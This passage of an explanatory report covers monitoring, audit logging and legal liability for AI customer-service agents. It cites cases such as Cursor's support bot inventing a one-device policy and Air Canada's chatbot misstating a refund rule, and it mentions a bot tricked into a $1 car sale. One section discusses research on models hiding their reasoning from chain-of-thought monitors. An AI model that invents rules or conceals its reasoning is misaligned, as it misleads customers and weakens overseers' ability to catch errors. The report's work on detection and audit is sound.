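In April 2025, the support agent for Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, made a much smaller error, and the public heard about it much sooner. Developers had noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. One asked customer support about it and got an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI agent that had made up the rule.

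The customer posted about the exchange on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many developers work on more than one machine, and readers took the policy to be real. Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) quotes the customer, who had cancelled a subscription and whose workplace was "purging it completely". Others said they were cancelling too. Moderators then locked the discussion and removed the post.

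About three hours later, Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that the answer was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised and said that the company was investigating whether a recent change to login security had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* gives the likely cause as a race condition (a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) that created unwanted login sessions on slow connections.

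The support agent had turned a software bug into a company policy, much as Wu's assistant turned error messages into a news story. As a result, customers believed in a restriction that did not exist, and the company lost a bug report, because a customer who is told that the logouts are "expected behavior" has no reason to report them again.

The three hours run from a public complaint to a public reply, though they are often the only delay mentioned. The detection delay starts at the first false email, and nobody has published the date of that email. According to a New York Times report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, the agent told "several customers" about the supposed policy, so the developer who posted was probably not the first to receive it. The detection delay may have been a day or some weeks.

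Cursor might have found the error itself by counting emails by topic, because several customers asked about the same new problem after a change to the login system. A reviewer who knew the company's terms would have recognised the one-device rule as false at once, but there were so few of these emails that a small random sample of replies could easily have missed them all.

There is no report that Cursor switched the agent off. Truell wrote that the company used AI as a "first filter" for support emails and would now label AI-written replies. He said the developer who raised the issue had received a refund. Labels may make customers more willing to question a reply, which could shorten the detection delay. But they don't make the replies more accurate, and the company would still be relying on customers to find the agent's mistakes.

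Not every customer goes to that trouble. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare start-up, told Goldman that she had reported a persistent fault to Cursor's support and received the same canned reply several times. She thought an AI had probably written it, and she stopped using the feature. Her experience became public because a journalist was already writing about Sam.

### Why did one error surface faster than the other?

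Cursor's error seems to have been easier to trace than Meta's, though Meta's did far more harm. The developer had the false statement in an email signed by Cursor's support service, and anyone at Cursor who read it could see that it was wrong. The policy also annoyed people who had never received the email, because it would have applied to them too. Instagram users whose accounts were stolen had no document connecting the theft to Meta's tool.

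Public complaints are an unreliable way to find errors, even in favourable cases. The Reddit post disappeared soon after it drew attention. If it had disappeared sooner, or come from someone with no audience, the agent might have kept telling people about the policy. Customers would not complain about errors they like, such as the retailer's 60-day refunds.

Outsiders were also involved in other well-known cases. In 2024, after a customer brought a claim, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Reuters describes how somebody tricked a car dealership's bot into selling a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. In Goldman's article, the security executive Amiram Shachar links the payment company Klarna's return to human staff to complaints about its chatbot's false answers, though this is an outsider's explanation.

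### Errors that companies catch themselves

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which a named company's own monitoring caught a customer-service agent's error before any outsider did, but such cases may not be rare. If Sinch's figures are right, more than 1,100 of the organisations it surveyed had rolled back an agent, and the press has reported only a handful of these rollbacks. The survey did not establish who noticed the faults, but it is hard to believe that customers or hackers found them all.

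A company has little reason to announce an error that it caught in time. Few people suffered from it, and those who did may never learn that an AI agent was responsible. Publicity can also be expensive. Reuters attributes a fall of more than 5% in Meta's share price to the Instagram incident. Meta had to file the dates of that incident because strangers had gained access to personal data. A retailer that discovers it has paid too many refunds can correct its help page without disclosing the error.

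Public collections of incidents have the same gap, because they depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database entry on Cursor is based on three news reports. It dates the incident to 19 April 2025, the day Goldman's article appeared, although the customer had posted earlier that week. Detection delays calculated from such entries would be wrong.

Engineering papers do report errors that companies found themselves, but usually without enough detail for a comparison. Pandey's cases are anonymous, and Chaitanya and Gundakaram found theirs in tests, so it is unknown how long those faults would have lasted with real customers.

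The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Leaving out errors that a company caught within hours makes monitoring look worse than it is, while leaving out errors that nobody has noticed yet makes it look better. Nobody can tell from public cases which omission is larger, so an average delay calculated from them would mean little.

The table compares the two incidents with the failures of Wu's personal assistant. Of the three cases, only Wu's has a published record of errors that the system's own operator caught.

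| Case | How the error came to light | Delay | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Unexplained, but hackers and victims were discussing it in public on the day Meta discovered it | 44 days by Meta's dates; two to three months if it began in March | Up to 20,225 people by Meta's count |
| Cursor, 2025 | A customer's public post | Unknown from the first false email; about three hours from the post to the company's reply | Several customers received the false policy |
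| Wu's assistant, 2026 | Mostly a person reading the output | 13 hours to 60 days, part of the longest spent on diagnosis | 22 incidents, one user |

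## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's decision?

On day 43, the retailer's accountant discovers that the agent is refunding goods bought more than 30 days ago. The model may have invented a rule, miscounted the days or followed a bad document, and each cause needs a different repair. The manager in charge can identify the cause only if the company began recording the necessary information weeks earlier, before anybody suspected a fault.

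### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers record what software does in logs, metrics and traces. A log lists events with their times, for example "09:14:12, refund of $80 accepted". A metric is a number measured over a period, such as refunds per hour. A trace records the path of a single job through all the systems that worked on it.

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one step, such as a call to the language model or an order lookup, with its start time, end time and details. It also records the ID of the trace and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use these IDs to put the steps back in order even if they ran on different computers.

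*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents reliable, gives an example in which several agents process a refund together. One agent approves the refund but labels the explanation "reason", while the payment software requires "refund_reason_code" and rejects the request. The log entries for the approval and the rejection carry the same trace ID, so an engineer can trace the rejected request back to the wrong label.

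That failure is easy to notice. In another of their examples, an agent that reimburses employees reads a receipt for a sightseeing tour, wrongly classifies the tour as a conference activity and pays, yet every span finishes successfully. A trace that holds only names and times would show the path the request took but not the decision that went wrong, so the spans also need to record what each step received and produced.

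The intermediate steps matter even when the result is right. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran an agent through 96 trials of small office tasks, such as updating an order, and planted one wrong decision in 72 of them. When the agent could try again after learning only that it had failed, it reached the correct final state in 99% of trials. But in half of the trials it took an unsafe step along the way, such as modifying the wrong order.

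With the full record, a program based on a language model found the exact faulty step in all 72 trials. This is encouraging, but the conditions were easy because each trial had at most one planted fault, always in the agent's own decisions. The trials did not include faults in documents, such as the retailer's.

Identifiers also have to link the agent's records to those of the systems it acts on. The retailer's agent can send its trace ID with the refund request, and the payment system can save the ID with the refund. The accountant can then find the conversation behind a suspicious refund. If an outside payment company won't store the ID, the agent's trace can include that company's refund number instead. Some tools start a new trace for every customer message, so a conversation ID has to link the traces from the same conversation.

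Such links are often weak. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, finds that researchers' logging systems capture activity within one agent well but record interactions between agents and other components less consistently. Most of the systems record from inside the agent's software, where the most context is available. A few record from outside, for example at the gateway through which tool calls pass, which can reveal actions that the agent's own software failed to log. A contact centre's payment system already provides an outside record of refunds, which the centre should use to check the agent's log.

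### One refund, span by span

Here is an invented trace of the coat refund. All the steps share the trace ID T-7F3 and the conversation ID C-5521.

| Time | Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Customer's message | She wants to return a coat from order 48213 and get her money back |
| 09:14:02 | Identity check | Signed in, and the account matches the order |
| 09:14:03 | Model call | Model version, instructions version 41; output: search the help pages |
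| 09:14:05 | Retrieval | Page "Returns", version 18: "You can return items within 60 days of purchase" |
| 09:14:06 | Tool call: order lookup | Argument: order 48213. Result: coat, $80, bought 17 January |
| 09:14:08 | Model call | Same model and instructions; output: refund the order |
| 09:14:11 | Tool call: refund | Arguments: order 48213, $80. Result: accepted, refund R-9107 |
| 09:14:13 | Reply | The agent tells her that $80 is on its way to her card |
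| 09:15:40 | Outcome | Closed without a handoff; the payment system confirms the refund on 5 March |

The transcript of the 3 March conversation contains only the customer's message and the reply. It doesn't include the purchase date, so even a reviewer who knows the 30-day rule would see nothing wrong.

The manager can use the trace to find the cause in a few minutes. The accountant's list contains refund R-9107, which is linked to trace T-7F3. The order lookup shows that the customer bought the coat 45 days earlier. The agent had the correct date, so the manager can rule out a faulty order system. The retrieved passage allows 60 days, so the model neither invented the rule nor miscounted. The manager then compares version 18 of the page with version 17, which allowed 30 days, and finds that an editor published the change at 08:50 that morning.

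Even if the agent had mentioned the 60 days in its reply, the transcript would have shown the error but not its cause. An invented rule and a rule copied from a bad page look the same to the customer. The retailer might have spent a week rewriting the model's instructions while the page stayed online.

The version number matters most after the web team has corrected the page. If the trace held only the page's name, anyone who looked up the page would find the 30-day rule and conclude that the model had misread it. To prevent this, the company can keep every published version of its help pages or copy the retrieved passage into each trace. Copying the passage is safer, because the search software may have used an old version of the page for hours after an edit.

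### What OpenTelemetry standardises

A contact centre may buy its agent, telephone system and monitoring software from different vendors. OpenTelemetry, an open project, gives software a common format for logs, metrics and traces, and its "semantic conventions" set the field names. The conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says they are now in a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved in June 2026, and that by 21 August the new repository had no official release and still marked them as "Development".

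They have also changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.40 was the first to include a span for retrieval, so an agent with older recording software may leave no standard record of its search.

The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, except for the error type, which is part of the wider standard.

| Question | Field | Limit |
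|---|---|---|
| Which conversation was it? | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Doesn't by itself lead to the payment record |
| Which version of the agent? | `gen_ai.agent.version` | The company decides what counts as a new version |
| Which model answered? | `gen_ai.response.model` | Can differ from the model name the agent requested |
| What were its instructions? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Can contain sensitive information |
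| What had the model read? | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Recording software may shorten it |
| Which passages did it find? | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Needs only a document ID and a relevance score |
| What did it ask a tool to do? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Can contain sensitive information |
| What did the tool return? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Defined only for successful calls |
| Why did a step fail? | `error.type` | Gives a category, such as "timeout" |

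A trace can follow these conventions and still be useless in the coat case. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before the move, marks the model's instructions and the chat history as "Opt-In", so the software records them only if somebody turns that setting on. Without those records, the retailer would know how long each model call took and how much text it processed, but not what the text was. The retrieval field would hold something like "returns, 0.95", without the page version or the sentence about 60 days. Companies can add their own fields for both, and should do so before they need them.

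### What is often missing

The log must record which versions of the instructions and the model produced each decision. OpenTelemetry's list of fields includes a prompt's name but not its version. A single version number for the agent is enough only if it lets an investigator find everything the model received. Gupta and colleagues give separate version numbers to the agent's instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory, and build each agent from a chosen set of versions. If refunds jump after a release, an engineer can then see which component changed. The log also needs the exact model version, because an agent may request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613", and the vendor may later assign the same general name to a different model.

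The trace should record every tool call, including failed calls and retries, with the exact text the model received, including any error message. If the recording software saves results only for successful calls, the trace in the parcel example will lack the "warehouse service unavailable" message that misled the agent. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, advises marking the parent span as failed whenever a tool call fails. This makes the failure easier to find, but it also flags conversations where the agent retried and succeeded.

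The model may also have seen only part of the data a tool retrieved. Gupta and colleagues advise that tools return only the fields the model needs, because irrelevant details can distract it. If a tool leaves out a field that matters, reviewers can explain the resulting mistake only by comparing the original system's response with the shortened version.

**Identity checks and permissions.** Wang, Sun and colleagues find that logging systems usually keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer record what the agent had permission to do. A log entry needs more detail than "identity verified". In Meta's case, a useful entry would have included the address on file, the address that received the link and the result of comparing them. The log should also record when a check wasn't run, so that a reviewer can distinguish a skipped check from one that ran but wasn't logged.

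When an AI agent hands a case to an employee, the trace should include the employee's case number and, later, the result. The employee usually works in another system, under a different case number. If the trace stops at the handoff, the company never learns that the employee had to reverse a refund or correct a false promise. Such corrections are one of the easiest signs of an agent's error to collect, because somebody who knows the policy has already examined the case.

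The company should keep the audio of phone calls, with time marks that connect it to the text. A voice agent may work from text that speech-recognition software has produced. If a customer says "fifteen" and the software writes "fifty", the agent's actions will match the transcription, and only the recording will reveal the mistake. The agent's speech can also differ from its text. A customer who interrupts may never hear the second half of a sentence, which explained the conditions, although the transcription contains all of it.

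### Can the agent's written reasoning explain its decision?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. For the coat, the model might write that the purchase was 45 days ago, the limit is 60 days and the customer is therefore eligible. This would lead the manager straight to the help page. But the model might write only that the customer is "within the return window" and then make the same tool call, in which case the manager couldn't see which limit it had used.

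The model generates its written reasoning the same way it generates its replies. This reasoning can influence the decision, because the model reads it before taking the next step. But it may omit things that influenced the decision, or include things that made no difference. An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the manager asks the agent on day 43 why it refunded the coat, the model will compose a plausible answer from whatever information it has at that point.

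AI safety researchers study this problem to catch agents that misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method misses some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two reasons why it might. OpenAI found that better basic training improves models' ability to solve problems without writing down the steps, and that some later training can increase their control over what they write. It calls both abilities imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

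The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports a similar trend from its tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

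Much of this research concerns agents that conceal what they are doing, which is a more serious danger than the retailer's problem of an agent following a bad help page. Caution is still needed with unintentional mistakes, because if a model can reach a decision without writing down how, the step that went wrong may be missing from its written reasoning.

Some tools reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that this reasoning is inferred and that the original agent never produced it. A company that stores reconstructed reasoning should label it as inferred, or an auditor may mistake it for a record of the agent's own reasoning.

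A replay gives better evidence of the cause. An engineer takes the recorded input to the second model call, changes "60 days" to "30 days" and runs the call again, stopping before any real refund. Because a model can answer the same input differently, the engineer should run each version perhaps 20 times. If the model requests the refund in all 20 runs with the original sentence and in none with the changed one, the original wording caused the request, even if the written reasoning didn't mention it. The test requires the complete input and the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then. Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest which sentence to change first.

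### What turns a log into an audit trail?

The manager trusts the retailer's own log, but a court, a regulator or an outside auditor may not, since the company could have lost or altered records that show it was at fault. An audit trail has to give them good reason to trust that the records are complete and unaltered.

The record must first be complete. Recording software can drop events when it is overloaded, so each entry should have a sequence number that makes gaps visible. The company can also compare the traces with totals from other systems. If the payment system shows 212 refunds by the agent in one day and the traces show 209, three refunds are missing from the traces. For actions that move money, it is safer to write one entry before the tool call and another after it. If the system crashes in between, the first entry shows that a refund may have gone through.

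The clocks of all the systems that record an agent's actions must agree, or the logs may show events in the wrong order. Suppose the payment system's clock runs five seconds behind the agent's. If the agent checks a customer's identity and issues a refund three seconds later, the refund will appear to come two seconds before the check, and an auditor may conclude that the agent paid someone whose identity it hadn't checked. Companies avoid this by synchronising their computers with a common time source and recording all times in one time zone. Parent IDs and sequence numbers can also be used to establish the order.

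The storage should be append-only, so people and programs can add entries but cannot change or remove them before a set date. Anyone who finds a mistake adds a correction and leaves the original entry in place.

Hash chaining makes tampering visible if somebody gets around that rule. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a small change to the text should produce a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it:

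fingerprint of record *n* = hash(fingerprint of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

For example, a toy rule could compute each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1.

| Record | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 1 × 7 + 80 = 87 | 087 |
| 2 | $450 | 87 × 7 + 450 = 1,059 | 059 |
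| 3 | $120 | 59 × 7 + 120 = 533 | 533 |

Suppose someone later changes the second refund to $45. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 87 × 7 + 45 = 654, which doesn't match the stored 059. If they also replace 059 with 654, the third record's stored 533 no longer matches, because 654 × 7 + 120 ends in 698. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later record as well.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the refund to $1,450 leaves the fingerprint at 059. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

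A hash chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log, because that person can recalculate every fingerprint. To guard against this, the company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor or someone else the person can't influence. The company can also use this copy to check whether anyone has deleted records from the end of the log. Hash chaining can't reveal events that the software never recorded, and it protects false entries as well as true ones.

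The company should also give control of the agent's records to people who do not run the agent. An engineer whose faulty release caused the refunds should be able to read the traces but not delete them. Because the traces contain customers' data, the system should log who reads them.

Finally, the company has to keep records for longer than errors stay hidden. If the retailer erases traces after 30 days and discovers the fault on day 43, it has lost the traces of 650 wrong refunds from the first 13 days. These include the traces from the morning of the edit, which would have been the clearest evidence of what changed. Meta's 44 days and the longest failures of Wu's assistant suggest that 30 days is too short. The law may require much longer periods for some records.

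### How can a company protect privacy without losing the evidence?

A complete record of customer conversations contains names, addresses, purchases and complaints. OpenTelemetry warns that the chat history is likely to contain personal data, and that search queries and tool arguments may too. This is a good reason to keep the recording of message content off by default, but a company that leaves it off cannot reconstruct the agent's decisions.

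Masking removes sensitive values before storage, for example by replacing all but the last four digits of a card number. Nubank masks sensitive fields in its log of every tool call. Masking works well for values that nobody will need again, but it can destroy evidence. If Meta had replaced every email address with the word "email", its records would not have shown that the hacker's address differed from the one on file.

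Logs with tokenised email addresses can still show whether a link went to the address on file. The software replaces each address with a code, uses the same code whenever that address appears, and keeps the list of codes in a separate, restricted system. A reviewer can then see that the address on file was E-381 and the link went to E-902, without learning either address. The codes should be random or depend on a secret key. If they are plain hashes, anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

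Free text is harder to mask because customers type card numbers, medical details and other people's names into ordinary messages. Masking software may hide an order number that looks like a card number. It will also miss some sensitive details, so the retailer should treat stored messages as sensitive even after masking.

A customer's request to delete personal data seems to conflict with append-only storage. One solution is to encrypt each customer's messages with a separate key and calculate the chain's fingerprints from the encrypted text. To delete the messages, the company destroys the key, which makes them unreadable but leaves the encrypted text and the chain intact. In the coat example, the retailer could still show that its agent refunded $80 after 45 days because of version 18 of the page, but could not tell who bought the coat. Destroying the key does not remove readable copies,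 such as those in a monitoring vendor's system or a set of test conversations, so the company needs to know where its traces have been copied. The law may not accept this as deletion, or may require the company to keep the messages.

Storage is cheap. Suppose the retailer's agent calls the model six times per conversation, and each call contains 32 kilobytes of instructions, history and retrieved text. At 10,000 conversations a day, the traces take up about 1.9 gigabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a full year of traces costs $14 a month to store. Recordings of 10,000 five-minute phone calls a day, at ordinary telephone quality, take up about 8.8 terabytes a year and cost roughly $175 a month to store at the same price. Software that makes traces searchable usually costs far more than the storage, so a company can keep recent traces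 searchable and move older ones to a plain archive.

Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is enough to measure response times. With a 1% sample, the retailer would have kept about 22 of its 2,200 wrong refunds. That would have been enough to find the bad page, but the retailer could not have explained the other decisions to the people affected. OpenTelemetry lists fields, such as the type of operation and the model's name, that software should fill in at the start of a span to help decide whether to keep it. But the software can't tell from these fields whether a conversation will end in a refund. A company that waits until the conversation is over can keep every trace in which the agent moved money, changed an account or disclosed personal data, and sample only the rest.

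## What records do courts and regulators expect?

A customer who loses money because of an AI agent's answer might sue. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars. The published decision describes which records each side produced and which ones the airline failed to produce.

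### How a passenger proved what the chatbot wrote

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the answer also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after the trip.

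Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the regular price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The error had probably gone undetected for longer, but nobody established when the chatbot first gave this answer.

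To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The screenshot settled what the chatbot had written. Air Canada's defence was short of evidence on almost every point:

| Air Canada's argument | What it supplied | The tribunal's response |
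|---|---|---|
| It isn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot | No explanation | The chatbot is part of the website, and the airline is responsible for all of it |
| The correct rule was on another page | A screenshot of part of that page | Customers have no reason to trust one part of the site more than another |
| Its contract terms ruled out the claim | A description of the terms, but no copy | Not proven |
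| It denied all of Moffatt's allegations, including the reduced fare of $380 per flight | No evidence of a different fare | $380 accepted |
| A $200 coupon should reduce the award | No evidence that Moffatt had accepted it | No reduction |

The tribunal drew an "adverse inference" against Air Canada about the fare, because the airline knew its own fares best but didn't provide evidence of them. If one side fails to provide relevant evidence and doesn't adequately explain why, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would have hurt that side's case.

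The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should apparently have been $670.88, because the tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

### Would a complete record have saved Air Canada?

A full trace of the conversation would probably not have changed the result. It would have confirmed the screenshot but would not have included the contract terms and fares that Air Canada failed to supply as evidence.

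A recording of a phone call might have helped more. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the chat, and an employee quoted the fare of about $380. There was no evidence of whether the employee mentioned the rule about applying before the trip. If a recording had shown that the employee explained the rule, Moffatt could hardly have claimed to rely on the chatbot after that call.

The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, a point on which the airline could also have produced monitoring records, such as dated tests comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy pages. Such records can also hurt the company. If the log had contained ten earlier complaints about the same answer, it would have shown that the airline had a chance to correct the chatbot and didn't.

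A trace would also have shown whether the chatbot invented the rule or copied it from an outdated text. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the policy as fabricated, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The airline could have used searchable traces to find everyone else who received the same answer.

The company's log matters most when the customer has no screenshot, because it is then the only record of the conversation. By the tribunal's reasoning about the fare, an adjudicator could hold a missing log against the company unless it had a good explanation. A reliable log also protects the company against a customer who edits a screenshot.

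Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision from British Columbia, and later rulings on customer-service agents are hard to find. One reason may be that most disputes involve small sums, which companies would rather refund than argue about. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), reports that no published South African case has addressed the question. They think South African courts may well reason as the Canadian tribunal did, and warn that a company may also be at risk from AI systems run by its outside service providers.

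### Does the EU AI Act require logs?

The EU AI Act's logging duties don't cover most customer-service agents. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one, so a retailer that builds and uses its own agent is both.

The table's text comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Commission's *Article 26*, and its dates come from the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex. The dates for high-risk systems apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

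| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, report risks and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
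| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video | Mark the output as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU delayed them because the technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

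Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. For all other high-risk systems, the log must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, and the provider must work out which events those are. The Act doesn't mention retrieved passages or versions of an agent's instructions, although the retailer needed both to explain the coat refund.

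Article 26 is more demanding. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

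### When does a customer-service agent become high-risk?

Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. A summary of the list by INNOQ, a software company, doesn't mention customer service. An agent that tracks parcels and issues refunds is therefore not high-risk, but a contact centre's use of AI can become high-risk in several ways.

The Commission's draft guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if one of its intended functions is high-risk, according to the law firm William Fry. If a bank's agent answers questions about cards and also assesses whether customers qualify for a loan, the logging duties would then cover the conversations about cards too. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reports that under the draft, companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms and want to avoid the stricter duties should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their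 documentation, marketing and contracts.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes an agent that decides who may receive public benefits as high-risk. The extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* also classes emotion-recognition software as high-risk, which could include a phone system that infers a caller's anger from their voice. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes software whose only purpose is to verify that callers are who they claim to be.

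A monitoring tool can be high-risk even when the AI agent it checks is not. INNOQ's summary lists software that monitors employees' performance as high-risk. If a contact centre uses the same program to score its AI agent and its human staff, scoring the staff could bring the program under the Act.

### What applies to ordinary agents now?

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, no later than the first interaction. DLA Piper (2026) explains that this covers AI agents but not simple rule-based replies or AI tools that employees use to write to customers. Providers needn't give the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. Lawyers writing on the business-law site Mondaq expect this exception to be very limited, and say they have often wondered whether a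 customer-service agent was human.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. An unlabelled email signed "Sam", like the one Cursor's agent sent in 2025, would probably break Article 50 of the EU AI Act if sent to a customer in the EU today.

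Article 50 requires disclosure but not logs. A company that wants to prove compliance should still record when each customer saw the notice and which wording it used.

### California's 15-minute rule

California's new law on handoffs, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue in the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars these businesses from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request.

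The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law makes allowances for emergencies and technical outages, and exempts most hospital communications.

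Only public prosecutors can enforce the California law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives only the lower figure, as the limit per violation. The law doesn't specify whether each affected customer counts as a separate violation. If so, a fault that blocks 50 handoffs could cost up to $495,000.

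AB 1609 doesn't require businesses to keep any records. The following list is an inference, based on AB 1609's rules, about which records an operator would need to prove that it had complied.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Time and wording of the customer's first request for a person | Starts the 15 minutes |
| Time an employee joined the conversation | Ends the first wait |
| Time the company offered an appointment, the appointment itself and the time of the actual call | Shows that the company used the alternative |
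| Start and end of every hold or transfer | Needed for the 15-minute and one-hour limits |
| Business hours on that day, with the time zone | The duty to offer a person applies only in regular hours |
| Start and end of any outage | May excuse a delay |
| Time and wording of the notice that the customer was dealing with AI | Shows disclosure |

Operators are most likely to lack the first record, the time when the customer asked for a person. Suppose a customer asks at 10:00, but the AI agent keeps trying to solve the problem and doesn't start the handoff until 10:12. An employee answers at 10:18. The handoff software records a wait of six minutes, although the customer has waited 18 minutes since asking. To measure the real wait, the company has to find the request in the text of the conversation, and the agent is an unreliable tool for finding it because it missed the request at 10:00.

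One late handoff doesn't necessarily break the law. A business acts in good faith if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so its staffing plans and waiting-time targets are evidence too.

The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the law became milder as it moved through the legislature. An early version allowed only five minutes. It also required a process for complaints from customers who couldn't get help from a person, but lawmakers later removed that requirement. For monitoring, this was probably the greater loss, because a failure to hand off usually shows up only in the transcript, and complaints would have alerted companies to it.

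### Longer records in finance

Financial firms already work under record-keeping rules that make no exception for new technology. The EU's securities law, MiFID II, requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and keep them for at least five years. If a client places an order through an AI agent, the firm should expect to have to keep the record for as long as it would for a human broker, even if the agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

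Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution that uses a high-risk agent meets the general duty to monitor it by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. The institution keeps the agent's logs with the other documents that this law requires, so a bank doesn't need to build a second archive. But the financial rules may require it to keep the logs for much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

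### How long may a company keep conversations?

However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says logs of decisions about individuals probably count as personal data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

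The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the conversation, so a company that deletes its logs after six months would have lost the record by then. But Air Canada received the refund application within a week, and a company can suspend deletion for a conversation as soon as a customer disputes it. The GDPR also allows a company to refuse a deletion request when it needs the data for a legal claim.

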